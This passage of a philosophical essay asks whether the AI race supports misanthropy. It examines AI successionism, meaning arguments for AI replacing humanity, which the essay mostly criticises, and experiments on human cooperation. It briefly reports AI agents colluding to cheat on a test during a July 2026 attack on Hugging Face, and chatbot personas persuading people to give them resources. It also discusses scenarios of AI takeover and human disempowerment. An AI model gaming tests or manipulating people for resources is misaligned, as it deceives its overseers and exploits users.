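A misanthrope can answer that greed and recklessness are everywhere, and that AI executives merely have more opportunity to act on them. That may be true, but the evidence would have to come from how ordinary people behave. The AI race would then illustrate the misanthrope's verdict without supporting it.

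### Bad people or bad incentives?

Blaming the AI race on bad incentives, as people often do, is a weaker defence of humanity than it looks, because misanthropes such as Kidd condemn the incentives too. In Daily Philosophy's *Transhumanism and Misanthropy*, he writes that the greed and wastefulness environmental misanthropes complain about are features of social and economic systems, and not necessarily vices of individuals. Someone who blames the system has so far agreed with him, and to avoid his conclusion she must also claim that people can change the system fairly easily.

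The best-known account of how a system can produce disaster without villains is "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Its title refers to the monstrous god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, they earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700.

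A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own pollution, so he is $299 better off whatever the others do. If all the farmers think only of profit, they therefore all end up with nothing. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each has a reason not to. Replacing the farmers with other businessmen would not save the lake, but an enforced fine of $300 a month for polluting would.

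Character still matters in this example. The farmer who gains $299 costs his 999 neighbours $1 each. If he cared about their losses even a third as much as his own, he would leave the filter on, because a third of $999 is $333. The farmers must be fairly selfish to ruin the lake, though perhaps no more selfish than many people are in business.

Even unselfish people can end up in an AI race. Suppose two developers care about everyone equally, but each thinks her own system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and her rival's has a 20 percent chance. If both are sure that the first system built will determine whether a catastrophe happens, each has an unselfish reason to win. They race because they disagree about who is more careful. A misanthrope might reply that each developer thinks too highly of herself, and that vanity is on Cooper's list.

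One could test whether character or structure matters more by changing one and leaving the other alone. If character were the main cause of the race, kinder executives would end it, and new rules for the present ones would achieve little. When governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, much the same companies switched to making substitutes, which suggests that structure was decisive in that case. Nobody has tried the equivalent for AI. The pauses of 2026 don't count because they were voluntary and short.

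Alexander did not expect ordinary rules to be enough in the long run. He feared that competition would eventually destroy everything people value unless a superintelligence that shared human values took charge. That solution would still require someone to build a superintelligence, which is a problem for anyone who fears the race to do so.

Bad structures can also make people worse. Kidd (2023), in *From Vices to Corruption to Misanthropy*, calls something corrupting if exposure to it tends to weaken people's virtues or encourage their vices. A workplace can do this by rewarding bad conduct, making good conduct harder or passing off vices as virtues. For example, an engineer at an AI company might ask for another month of safety tests and be blamed for a late launch, while a colleague who skips the tests is promoted and their manager praises his boldness. After a few years, she may stop asking.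 The incentives would explain why she changed, but she would still be less conscientious than before.

Kidd's account of corruption makes it hard to excuse people entirely by pointing to their circumstances. It also gives a reason to change those circumstances before many people have adapted to them.

### The misanthrope's replies

Svoboda argues that blaming capitalism, nationalism or some other social force doesn't absolve humanity, because people create these forces and keep them going. He accepts that individuals rarely choose the society they live in, but thinks this excuses only individuals, not the species. He adds that great atrocities have occurred under many different political, economic and religious systems, so they can't be blamed on any single system.

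The second point is good, but the first depends on treating humanity as something that can make decisions. Svoboda says that we would not blame a rodent-like species for wrecking its planet, because it could neither understand the risk nor change its behaviour. Individual humans can do both. Humanity as a whole can understand the risk, but it is poorly equipped to act together because it has no world government and almost two hundred states have to bargain with one another. When it fails to restrain AI, some of that failure is more like the rodents' incapacity than a deliberate choice.

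In *Misanthropy and Misanthropes*, Norlock (2021) borrows a better way to assign blame from the philosopher Claudia Card. On Card's view, an institution can be evil even if nobody in it is malicious, as long as its normal operation will lead to intolerably harmful injustice and those with the power to change it can reasonably foresee this. If frontier AI development meets this standard, the blame falls first on governments and companies. Norlock adds that ordinary people with a small share of power can be complicit too, but their share of the blame seems correspondingly small.

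The same applies to the argument that the public buys the products. A person who pays for a chatbot helps fund the next model, but she contributes very little, may need it for her job, and may know little about the danger. Svoboda is suspicious of this last excuse because he thinks people often avoid learning about wrongs they benefit from. He suggests looking at what they do once they know. When he teaches students how factory farms treat animals, many are somewhat disgusted, but almost all of them keep buying the farms' products.

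This is only a teacher's impression, as Svoboda more or less admits, but it is believable. It is less useful for judging people who pay for AI. A customer who looks into the risk of extinction will find experts who think it is serious and others who think it is absurd, so she can remain unsure in good faith.

The misanthrope has a much stronger case about the treatment of animals themselves. People slaughter billions of farm animals every year, many of them after lives of crowding, confinement and pain. The practice is close to ubiquitous, since most people eat the products, and entrenched, since farms, shops and family meals all depend on it. Svoboda argues that it would not be difficult to relieve some of the pain, but that hardly anyone will accept the higher prices or lower profits this would mean. A critic could deny that animals matter morally, but few people believe this consistently.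 Nearly everyone thinks it wrong to torture a dog for fun, and it isn't obvious that wanting cheap meat is a much better reason to make an animal suffer.

The argument that humanity deserves condemnation for its treatment of animals does not depend on how AI is built. If that argument fails, a similar argument from the AI race is unlikely to succeed, because the race involves fewer people, a less certain harm and more plausible excuses. Svoboda thinks that Cooper focuses too narrowly on animals, and that humanity would deserve condemnation even if people stopped abusing them, because people are also unjust to one another, indifferent to future generations and destructive of nature. Reckless AI development could be an example of that indifference, but it would be a small part of his case.

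One objection to the whole argument is that most people don't experience life as full of moral failure. Their friends are kind, and strangers generally leave them alone or help them. *An Error Theory for Misanthropy* replies that people habitually ignore or suppress signs of their failings, and that creatures with many failings would be especially likely to do so. This is plausible in the case of eating meat, since few people who eat it want to see a slaughterhouse. But a misanthrope could use the same reply to dismiss any evidence of goodness, so the reply is more convincing when there is independent evidence that people are ignoring something.

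### Does it matter whether people are good deep down?

In *Humankind* (2020), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman argues that most people are decent deep down and inclined to cooperate. If he is right, this might seem to refute misanthropy.

Kidd thinks that whether people are naturally good is beside the point. He is judging how humankind lives now, and he compares this with Rousseau's distinction between "natural man", who was peaceable and content, and "civilised man", whom society has corrupted. A misanthrope can believe that people were once innocent, or would be in better conditions, and still condemn what they have become. Even if every AI engineer is naturally decent, the industry may not be behaving decently.

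But Bregman's claim matters for what to do next. If modern life has corrupted a cooperative species, better laws and institutions might restore the cooperation, whereas if people are bad by nature, laws can only restrain them. Schopenhauer took the second view, comparing human beings to tigers and wolves in strong muzzles. But people impose these laws on themselves, which shows some foresight and self-control. A law against reckless AI would be evidence that people are tempted to be reckless, and also that they can recognise the temptation and do something about it.

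Misanthropes disagree about how far humanity's failings could change. Kidd says that people are "contingently corrupted" by the conditions of their world, so in principle they could have turned out better. Halwani writes that the failings seem to come from human nature itself. Svoboda doesn't explain why humans are so bad, but he observes that atrocities occur under every kind of system. This counts against Kidd's view, because if no system has ever prevented atrocities, it is harder to believe that systems are the whole cause. How good people can be under well-designed rules is partly a question for experiments on cooperation.

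### Kant's objection, and a difficulty for fatalists

In his lectures on ethics, Immanuel Kant described how "long, sad experience" of falsehood, ingratitude and injustice can lead a person to misanthropy. He also believed that all human beings have a tendency, which he called radical evil, to put self-interest before the moral law. But according to Kidd, he rejected misanthropy because he thought it violated human dignity. For Kant, people have this dignity because they are rational and capable, at least in principle, of choosing to do right, so they keep it however badly they behave.

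This is a strong objection to hating people or treating them as worthless. It would rule out the view that a catastrophe would be no great loss because of how people have behaved. It is weaker against a misanthrope who judges only that humanity has behaved badly, since one can condemn a fraudster and still insist on his right to a fair trial. Condemning him even implies a kind of respect, because it assumes that he could have chosen differently.

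That assumption is a problem for anyone who combines misanthropy with fatalism. If nobody could have prevented an AI disaster, it is hard to see how humanity could deserve blame for failing to prevent it. Svoboda's verdict on his imaginary species depends on the species having a remedy and choosing not to use it. A convincing fatalist argument that the race was unstoppable would therefore make humanity look more like the blameless rodents.

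Someone who is both a fatalist and a misanthrope could condemn people for their motives even if the result would have been the same anyway, as one might condemn a man for pushing a rival's car that was already rolling off a cliff. Or she could mean that people were able to stop and refused to, which is consistent with misanthropy but isn't really fatalism.

### Living with a low opinion of humanity

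Someone who accepts the misanthropic verdict still has to decide how to respond to it. Kidd describes four main stances that misanthropes have taken, and says there are others. Kant named the first two, the Enemy of Mankind and the Fugitive from Mankind. The Enemy wishes people harm, and may attack them or simply hope for a disaster. Kidd mentions members of an online misanthropy forum who ask where a giant meteor is when you need one. The Fugitive withdraws, either because other people are dangerous or because living among them might make him as bad as they are. Buddhist monasteries offer this kind of refuge, with fewer of the temptations that encourage vice in ordinary life.

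Kant associated hatred with violence and fear with flight. Kidd replies that fear can also make people attack, and that hatred can make them stay away. He therefore classifies misanthropes by what they do rather than what they feel.

Kidd added the other two stances, the Activist and the Quietist. The Activist tries to reform humankind through large projects. The Quietist expects no great reform and tries to live decently and inconspicuously among people without picking up their faults. Kidd's example of a Quietist is the early Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi, who thought that ambitious schemes for improving the world were part of what was wrong with it. Cooper, also a Quietist, denies that this means indifference. He says a Quietist can still relieve the suffering of some creatures, but concentrates on what one person can sensibly hope to achieve.

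Confucius (551 to 479 BC) is Kidd's main example of an Activist. He sometimes wished to leave the society he was trying to reform, but his ethics was about living well with others, so he did not consider leaving a real option for a moral person. Violence would also have defeated his purpose, which was to restore a social order. So he persisted with his reforms through decades of rejection and ridicule.

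A gatekeeper in the *Analects*, the collection of sayings and stories about Confucius, describes him as the man who keeps doing what he knows is impossible. Confucius's disciple Zilu explains that a gentleman takes office because it is right, even though he knows that the Way, the proper moral order, will not prevail. Confucius was often miserable about this and once exclaimed, "I should just give up!" He lost hope late in life, which brought him closer to Quietism.

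Kidd calls this painful movement between stances the misanthropic predicament. A person may be angry enough to want to hurt someone, then long to get away from everybody, then recover some hope and join a campaign. The other campaigners' self-righteousness eventually puts her off, and she retreats into private life until the cycle begins again. Someone who despairs of the AI industry could easily go through all this in a year. Her opinion of humanity would stay low throughout, which is good evidence that the opinion doesn't determine the response.

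Kidd's four stances don't show how common each response is. He draws on philosophers and religious traditions, and writers on virtue are probably less violent than the average person. His examples show that a misanthrope can be a reformer, but not that most are. O'Donnell (2022), in *Pessimism, Political Critique, and the Contingently Bad Life*, similarly argues that philosophical pessimism doesn't have to lead to fatalism or withdrawal from politics.

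### When does a dark thought make someone a misanthrope?

Norlock agrees with much of the condemnation of humanity but is wary of calling it misanthropy. She worries that definitions like Kidd's would include almost any adult who watches the news and exclaims that people are awful. Her best counterexample is Card, who spent years writing about atrocities. But when Norlock tried to persuade her to give human responsibility for evil a more central place in her outlook, Card smiled and said she believed that people could be ethical and caring and were "capable of great change".

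Norlock therefore suggests reserving the word "misanthrope" for people who let the negative verdict govern their outlook or character. Others may have misanthropic thoughts alongside different ones, and may decide not to let those thoughts rule them. This seems a sensible way to describe many people who are angry about AI. A man who reads about a reckless launch and mutters that humanity is hopeless has had a misanthropic thought, but if he then spends the evening helping his neighbour move house, misanthropy probably isn't his considered philosophy.

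She also points out that rejecting misanthropy doesn't make anyone good. People who think well of humanity have often done little about poverty or animal suffering, while some misanthropes work hard on both.

Halwani goes further and argues that a misanthrope can be fully virtuous, which means having the right feelings and motives as well as doing the right thing. He distinguishes a condemnatory outlook, on which people fail because they are wicked, from a sympathetic one, on which they fail because they are weak. His example is a woman he saw kick a pigeon out of her way on a pavement. A condemnatory misanthrope sees a corrupt person who could have acted otherwise, while a sympathetic one sees a troubled person whose upbringing and surroundings helped make her that way.

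Condemnatory and sympathetic misanthropes may both decide to help humanity, but Halwani thinks the condemnatory misanthrope will tend to help grudgingly and will find real friendship difficult. The sympathetic misanthrope counts himself among those who need help, which protects him from feeling contempt. If he seriously wants to help, he also has a reason to acquire practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation requires and how to do it. Aristotle held that nobody can have practical wisdom without the other virtues. Halwani argues that even a misanthrope who dislikes people in general can develop these virtues, because someone who dislikes people, unlike someone who hates them, can still be fond of particular people and treat everyone well.

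His argument shows that misanthropy and virtue are compatible, not that they often go together. Sympathy is also in some tension with Kidd's definition of misanthropy as condemnation. The more someone explains human failings by weakness and bad luck, the less she seems to condemn anyone. She might see AI executives as frightened, ambitious people in a competition that none of them can stop alone, and want laws that would make it easier for them to behave well. She could still call humanity a failure, but she would have no reason to think it deserved a catastrophe.

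## Should people who think badly of humanity welcome its replacement by AI?

AI successionism is the view that the end of humanity would not be a catastrophe if the right kind of AI took over. Most of its best-known supporters argue from high hopes for AI, and several seem quite fond of people, even though the view may look like the natural conclusion of misanthropy.

### Who wants a successor

In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Philosophers normally use the word for prejudice against animals. The journalist Sigal Samuel retells the story in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page saw digital life as a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Neither account is Page's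 own, and they leave it unclear whether he would accept human extinction or expected people and machines to share the future.

Richard Sutton, who later won a Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, said in 2023 that people should prepare for the succession from humanity to AI and not fear it. He compares AIs to children, whom parents teach for a while and then let go.

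The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. He has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that the movement doesn't favor intelligent beings made of flesh over other kinds. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants a "worthy successor". According to a press report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, he means an AI so powerful and wise that people "would gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life".

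Samuel attended one of Faggella's symposia in New York in September 2025 and met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. She concludes that successionism is not a fringe view. But attending one of these symposia doesn't mean agreeing with successionism. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to say that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. If Faggella is right, successionism is still very unusual outside such gatherings, though a few people can matter a great deal if they build frontier models.

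Successionism is easy to confuse with the view that AI should make decisions for humans. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity should hand some authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei denied wanting this. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he called turning over governance to AI "a bad idea" and complained that people confuse it with letting AI drive a car or design a drug. A person can want AI to make decisions because she thinks humans would live longer and better that way, whereas a successionist thinks it would be fine if there were no humans left.

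### Better lives than ours

The philosopher Derek Shiller gave the most careful argument for replacement in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He starts from the principle that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so with a fairly small sacrifice. He argues that people may soon be able to create artificial beings and choose their physical and mental traits, including traits that would make their lives better than ours. Since those beings would need resources that humans now use, he concludes that we should engineer our own extinction and leave the planet to them.

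Shiller's argument doesn't require a low opinion of humanity. Its premises would be just as plausible if everyone were kind and honest, as long as artificial beings could be happier than humans.

The premise about artificial lives is the least secure, because nobody knows whether an AI can have experiences. A system trained on human writing could describe joy beautifully without feeling anything, because it learned from people who did feel joy. This uncertainty also matters for Faggella, who told the New York audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, a flame for which humanity is only the current torch. If AI systems feel nothing, replacing humanity with them would extinguish that flame.

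Suppose that a world of AIs would be ten times as good as ours if they were conscious and worth nothing if they were not, and that each possibility has a 50 percent chance. (The figures are invented, and our own world counts as 1.) Replacing humanity now would have an expected value of

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5,

which looks like an excellent bet. But if people first found out whether AIs were conscious, and made way for them only if they were, the expected value would be

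0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5.

Waiting is better unless the loss from delay exceeds 0.5, because a mistaken replacement could never be reversed. A successionist can reply that we may never find out whether replacement would be a mistake. The first calculation would then still favour replacement, but only for someone prepared to risk every human life at even odds for the sake of beings who may not be there to benefit.

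It is also unclear why humans would have to disappear. Suppose the AIs are conscious, the good that AIs and humans produce is proportional to their resources, and AIs produce ten times as much good as humans with the same resources. If humans kept 1 percent of the resources, the total would be 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1 = 9.91, compared with 10 if they kept nothing. Removing the last humans would add less than 1 percent. If humans kept half, the total would be only 5.5, so Shiller's argument is stronger on a crowded planet, where humans would need a larger share, than in a civilisation that has spread into space. Even on a crowded planet, the argument supports giving AIs a larger share more clearly than it supports human extinction.

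Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who talks as if the universe had preferences. It works less well against Shiller, because a conscious AI would also be someone, and its happiness would matter to it. Her point does show, though, that gains for other beings could not compensate us for what we would lose by going extinct.

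Verdon's argument is more vulnerable to her objection. He believes that physics favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy, and that we should help this process. Even if he is right about the physics, that doesn't give us a reason to help, just as we have no reason to start a forest fire because it would release energy much faster than the trees would have.

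The economist Robin Hanson makes another argument, which doesn't depend on thinking badly of people. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he says that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and that AIs are our descendants because they inherit our culture. His definition also counts a pebble set moving by another pebble as a descendant, though not a very valuable one, so being a descendant can't be enough to earn an inheritance. Hanson's own tests for which descendants most deserve indulgence include how little they hurt the others, and an AI that killed our grandchildren would do very badly on that test. One reader replied that people care about particular people they know and about humanity, but rarely about descendants as such.

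### If it is coming anyway

Sutton's case depends less on how good AI lives would be. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no person or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. From this he concluded that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable.

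The first step is true today, but people could change the political situation it describes. The middle two are forecasts that many researchers find plausible. The last is doubtful as a general rule, since the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. Sutton could answer that the gap between a superintelligence and a person would be more like that between a person and a chimpanzee, and chimpanzees have very little say in their own future. That makes the last step fairly likely if the others hold, but far from inevitable.

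Even if replacement were inevitable, that would not make it welcome. The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a review of Adam Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), observes that the mortality of individuals doesn't justify suicide or homicide. Likewise, our species will almost certainly end some day, but that is no reason to end it now.

Some people in the industry expect AI to take control from humanity but do not celebrate it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule over a permanently disempowered humanity. He told her that he would prefer a different outcome, but that superintelligence was now unstoppable and he feared that everyone might die instead. He sounds more like a fatalist than a successionist, and nothing he said suggests that he thinks people deserve to lose control.

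The OpenAI strategist Dean Ball describes how such an outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, he imagines a company whose AI systems do almost everything better than people. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to step aside. If this happens across the economy, people lose control of commerce. Ball does not consider this a positive vision. Like the fish farmers in "Meditations on Moloch", each owner would be acting sensibly alone, which suggests that common rules could help.

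A more reasonable version of the argument from inevitability is that if we can't prevent a successor, we should at least try to make it a good one. That is a reason to go slowly and learn what a good successor would be like, which is the opposite of what Verdon's movement recommends.

### Does a bad species deserve to end?

Only the third argument for replacement is misanthropic. The claim is that humanity is morally too bad to deserve to continue, and that AI would be better. Faggella sometimes sounds similar. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes a post in which Faggella wrote that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. But the remark shows contempt for human limitations more than for human wickedness, and his main argument is about the greater value a successor could create.

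Even if the misanthrope is right that humanity is, on the whole, morally bad, it doesn't follow that the world would be better without us. The philosopher Todd May considered a similar question in a 2018 New York Times essay, *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?* He tentatively answered that extinction would be a tragedy, because art, science and much else of value would be lost, but that it might also be a good thing, because people cause other animals so much suffering. He added that the case for not creating future people is very different from a demand that living people end their lives, since the living have a great deal to lose.

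Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) replied that if humans are destroying the world, they could simply stop destroying it. This is a strong point against anyone who hopes to persuade people to die out voluntarily. If you could persuade eight billion people to have no children, you could surely persuade them to eat less meat. Kirsch similarly observes in *The Revolt Against Humanity*, in a passage Kidd quotes in his review, that the moral case for extinction is unlikely to prevail because of the same selfishness its proponents complain about.

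Older proposals for humanity to die out face the practical objection that nobody would agree to extinction. This objection gives much less protection against AI successionism, because a few companies could replace humanity with AI without persuading anyone.

May later expanded his essay into a book, *Should We Go Extinct?* Kidd discusses it in Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now* and suggests that the answer may be yes if people go on living in violent, wasteful and cruel ways, but no if they manage to build a fairer and more sustainable world. He thinks a pessimistic misanthrope will doubt that people can reform, because human failings are so entrenched. But a conditional answer gives everyone a reason to attempt reform before considering extinction.

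May also suggests that human extinction might be "a proper retribution" for what people have done to animals. Kidd wonders instead whether we should stay and repair some of the damage, though he admits that people have been more eager to cause it. His suggestion seems better for the victims, since people can't repair any of the harm once they are extinct.

Replacing humanity with AI might not help animals. May's argument is about a world without us, in which other creatures might recover, but a world run by AIs could be just as bad for them, or worse. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who called future machines our "mind children", expected them to spread through space and turn matter, living or dead, into computers. A misanthrope who cares mainly about animals and forests would need some evidence that AIs will care about them too.

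Kirsch's book also shows that people who would welcome a world without humans disagree about technology. Those he calls Anthropocene antihumanists condemn humanity for wrecking nature and see science and technology as expressions of its arrogance, while transhumanists want to use technology to surpass human limits. An Anthropocene antihumanist could regard building a superintelligence as the most arrogant thing humans have ever attempted, and not want it to succeed.

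### A successor made by the people it replaces

The misanthropic argument also requires the AI that replaces us to be morally better than we are. But developers train AI systems on human writing, which records our lies and cruelty among other things, and then hurry to release them ahead of rivals. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents worked together to cheat on a test, which a misanthrope would condemn if people did it.

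One reply is that AI might turn out better than the people who made it, as children often turn out better than their parents. Human writing also contains a great deal of kindness and moral argument, and developers can reward a model for behaving well in a way that nobody can reward a whole society. Perhaps an AI could learn our ideals without our temptations, since it has no hunger and no family to favour.

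AI might turn out better than humanity, but a misanthrope has trouble explaining why he would expect it to. To make a mind that is reliably better than ours, people would need to be patient, honest about their failures and willing to give up profit. If they have these qualities, humanity isn't as bad as he says, and if they don't, he has little reason to expect a good successor from them. He could hope that a few exceptional engineers will manage it, or that bad people will do it by luck. But exempting the engineers conflicts with a judgment that was supposed to cover how people behave in their ordinary work, and relying on luck is unwise when the result can't be undone.

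The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a more general kind of distrust in his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*. He starts from a view he associates with Yudkowsky and calls deep atheism, that neither nature nor intelligence is good by default. Yudkowsky also thinks that value is fragile, so that if an extremely powerful AI had values even slightly different from ours, the future it made might contain almost nothing we care about. Carlsmith points out that nature also produced human values, which differ from person to person. If a small difference between us and an AI is disastrous, a small difference between two people might be too, once both had unlimited power. One might fill the galaxy with blissful creatures who never achieve anything, and the other with great artists who suffer for their work, and each would think the other had wasted it.

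Carlsmith's reasoning lowers our trust in humans without raising our trust in AI, so it doesn't support the conclusion a successionist might draw, that we may as well trust AI because people are no safer. It is a reason to keep power divided and not to give anyone, human or AI, unlimited power. The reasoning also carries a risk, because a person who trusts only his own values has a motive to seize control before someone else does.

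The reasoning also depends on value being that fragile. People with different religions and tastes share cities fairly well, which suggests that good outcomes don't require exact agreement. Carlsmith's reader could answer that those people have limited power and need one another's cooperation, and that neither would be true of a superintelligence.

Carlsmith has also appeared on Faggella's podcast, *The Trajectory*, in an episode whose title describes his idea of a successor as "a wiser, AI-powered civilization". Such a civilisation could still include people.

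### Who would have to agree

A negative verdict on humankind as a group does not settle what anyone may do to its members. A historian can condemn the Roman Empire for its slavery and conquests without thinking that a plague would have been a fair punishment for the Romans, many of whom were slaves. About 130 million children are born every year, and they have done nothing wrong. In discussing May's book, Kidd points out that the industrial abuse of animals and nature is worst in rich countries. Extinction as retribution would therefore also punish subsistence farmers who had very little to do with that abuse.

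The misanthrope might say that nobody has to die early, because people could stop having children and AIs could look after the last generation. This would solve one serious problem with other kinds of voluntary extinction. The New Atlantis raises the question of how a society that had decided to disappear would keep functioning in the meantime, since most of the work would seem absurd. Capable machines would keep essential services running and care for the last old people.

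Most people want children, or want there to be children, and plan their lives around a future that includes them. Benatar, who thinks it would be better if humanity died out by not reproducing, admits that this is unlikely to happen. Kulveit says that the main ways of imposing replacement by AI on people who don't want it are force and trickery, and that people alive today have no right to make such a decision for every future generation.

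Kulveit allows that a much wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over to something else, but he accuses successionists of sliding from this modest claim to the much stronger one that whatever succession happens by default will be good. He also warns against treating success at persuasion as progress in ethics. Some chatbot personas have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, though nobody thinks these systems have exceptional moral insight. If people agreed to step aside because a superintelligence asked them to, it would be hard to know how much their agreement should count.

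### The comfort of siding with the successor

Most of Kulveit's essay is about why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. He thinks ideas often catch on because they relieve a tension between things people already believe. Someone who builds AI may know the arguments that it could kill everyone, work to make it more capable anyway, and still want to see himself as a good person. Other people are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread extinction, or have grown up believing that technology makes life better. They may also want to be on the winning side.

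The belief that AI's builders are heroes on the right side of history, and that the future will be good, would relieve all of this at once. Less extreme beliefs can give some of the same relief, such as the belief that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. Successionists go further and hold that the feared outcome is good. Kulveit thinks misanthropy can contribute to this view, because losing humanity is less dreadful if humanity was never much good.

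Someone who is frightened of AI might begin to speak of people with contempt because believing "we deserve it" may be easier to bear than believing that something wonderful is about to be destroyed for no good reason.

The theory is attractive, but Kulveit presents no survey or experiment to support it. He expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development. The AI company staff at Faggella's symposium fit that prediction, but the same pattern would appear if people who already liked the idea of digital successors were more inclined to take jobs at AI companies. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to follow new employees for several years and see whether their views changed.

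Explaining why people like a belief does not refute it. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he says he is setting aside whether it is true, and for most of his essay he does. A critic could explain the appeal of fearing AI in a similar way, since it may be exciting to feel that you have understood a terrible secret the rest of the world is ignoring. That would not make the danger any less real.

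If an engineer believes in a worthy successor because they need to for their peace of mind, that is a reason to discount their opinion when they give no argument for it. But Shiller gives an argument, and anyone can check its premises without knowing Shiller's motives.

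## Are people too selfish to cooperate on AI?

A person can hate the idea of AI replacing humanity and still expect people to let it happen, because every company and country will put itself first. Researchers can test this cynical expectation. The most useful tests put people in a collective action problem, like the fish farmers on their lake, and make cooperation cost them real money.

### How many people are selfish?

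Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, divided 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens, worth money at the end. Each could keep her tokens or put some into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so a student who put in g tokens ended up with

20 − g + 0.4 × G,

where G is the group's total contribution. Giving up a token brings back only 0.4, so a selfish student gives nothing, whatever the others do. But the same token earns the whole group 1.6. If all four give everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. A student who keeps everything while the other three give everything gets 44.

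The students played only once, so nobody could build a reputation. Besides making an ordinary contribution, each student filled in a table with how many tokens she would give if the others gave an average of 0, 1, and so on up to 20. One member of each group, chosen by a die roll, then had to contribute the amount in her table, so everyone had a reason to fill it in honestly.

Thirteen students, about 30 percent, wrote zero in every row, as a cynic would have predicted for everyone. Twenty-two students, exactly half, were conditional cooperators, meaning that they gave more when others gave more. Most of them gave somewhat less than the others did, and only four matched the others exactly. Six more students roughly matched the group up to about 10 tokens and then gave less and less, and the remaining three followed none of these patterns.

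That small shortfall can ruin cooperation over time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a third of a large group gives nothing and everyone else gives 80 percent of the previous round's average. The average then falls by about 47 percent each round, from 10 tokens to 5.3, then 2.8, then 1.5. Someone who arrived in the fourth round would think nearly everybody was selfish, although two thirds of the group had been willing to give. Fischbacher and colleagues tentatively offer this explanation for why contributions fall in almost all experiments that repeat the game. They expect free riding to be widespread among anonymous strangers even where most people are conditional cooperators. A cynic might predict the same result, but for the wrong reason, and would overlook the remedy of dealing with the minority who give nothing.

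One way to deal with free riders is to let others punish them. In Fehr and Gächter (1999), *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, players could pay to reduce a free rider's earnings. Many did, though they gained nothing material from it, and they punished people more heavily the further their contributions fell below the group's standard. Cooperation rose considerably. A purely selfish person would never pay to punish a stranger, though people who punish out of anger are not necessarily benevolent. But when Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar experiment in 16 cities, players in some cities also punished generous people, and the chance to punish increased cooperation much less there.

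### Lost wallets

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues' *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019) studied people who, unlike students in a laboratory, did not know that researchers were watching them. Research assistants took 17,303 wallets to reception desks at banks, museums, post offices, hotels and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each assistant told an employee that he had found the wallet in the street, said he was in a hurry, and left. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a shopping list and business cards with an email address. Some contained no money, and others contained the local equivalent of $13.45.

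Employees contacted the owners of 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. Employees there contacted the owners of 46 percent of the wallets without money, 61 percent of those with $13.45, and 72 percent of those with $94.15.

Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain this, since security cameras and bystanders made no meaningful difference. People also weren't reporting the wallets and keeping the cash, because more than 98 percent of the money was still in the wallets the researchers collected. Employees were about nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it held a key, which was useful only to the owner, so some of them evidently cared about the owner. In surveys, people also said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing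 if it held more money.

Cohn and colleagues then asked 299 people to guess the American results. On average they expected employees to report 73 percent of the empty wallets, 65 percent of those with $13.45 and 55 percent of those with $94.15. "We mistakenly assume that our fellow human beings are selfish," Cohn said in a University of Zurich press release. Compared with the results from the three countries, the guesses were too cynical about the fullest wallets but far too trusting about the empty ones. People wrongly expected others to be less honest when more money was at stake. The predictions of 279 leading economists were more accurate, but they also expected slightly fewer reports of the fullest wallets.

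The experiment has weaknesses. Ethics Unwrapped's *Lost Wallet Found Honesty* suggests that the assistant may have set a good example by handing the wallet in. The share of wallets reported ranged from 14 percent to 76 percent between countries, but some of that gap may reflect differences in how people use email. When researchers later repeated the experiment in China, which had one of the lowest reporting rates, they found that many employees who never emailed the owner had kept the wallet safe for him.

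For AI, the bigger limitation is that an employee can return a wallet without relying on anyone else. She loses nothing if the clerk at the next desk keeps one. An AI developer has much more at stake than the $94.15 in a wallet, and it may lose a great deal if it holds back while its rival continues.

### Are cynics better informed?

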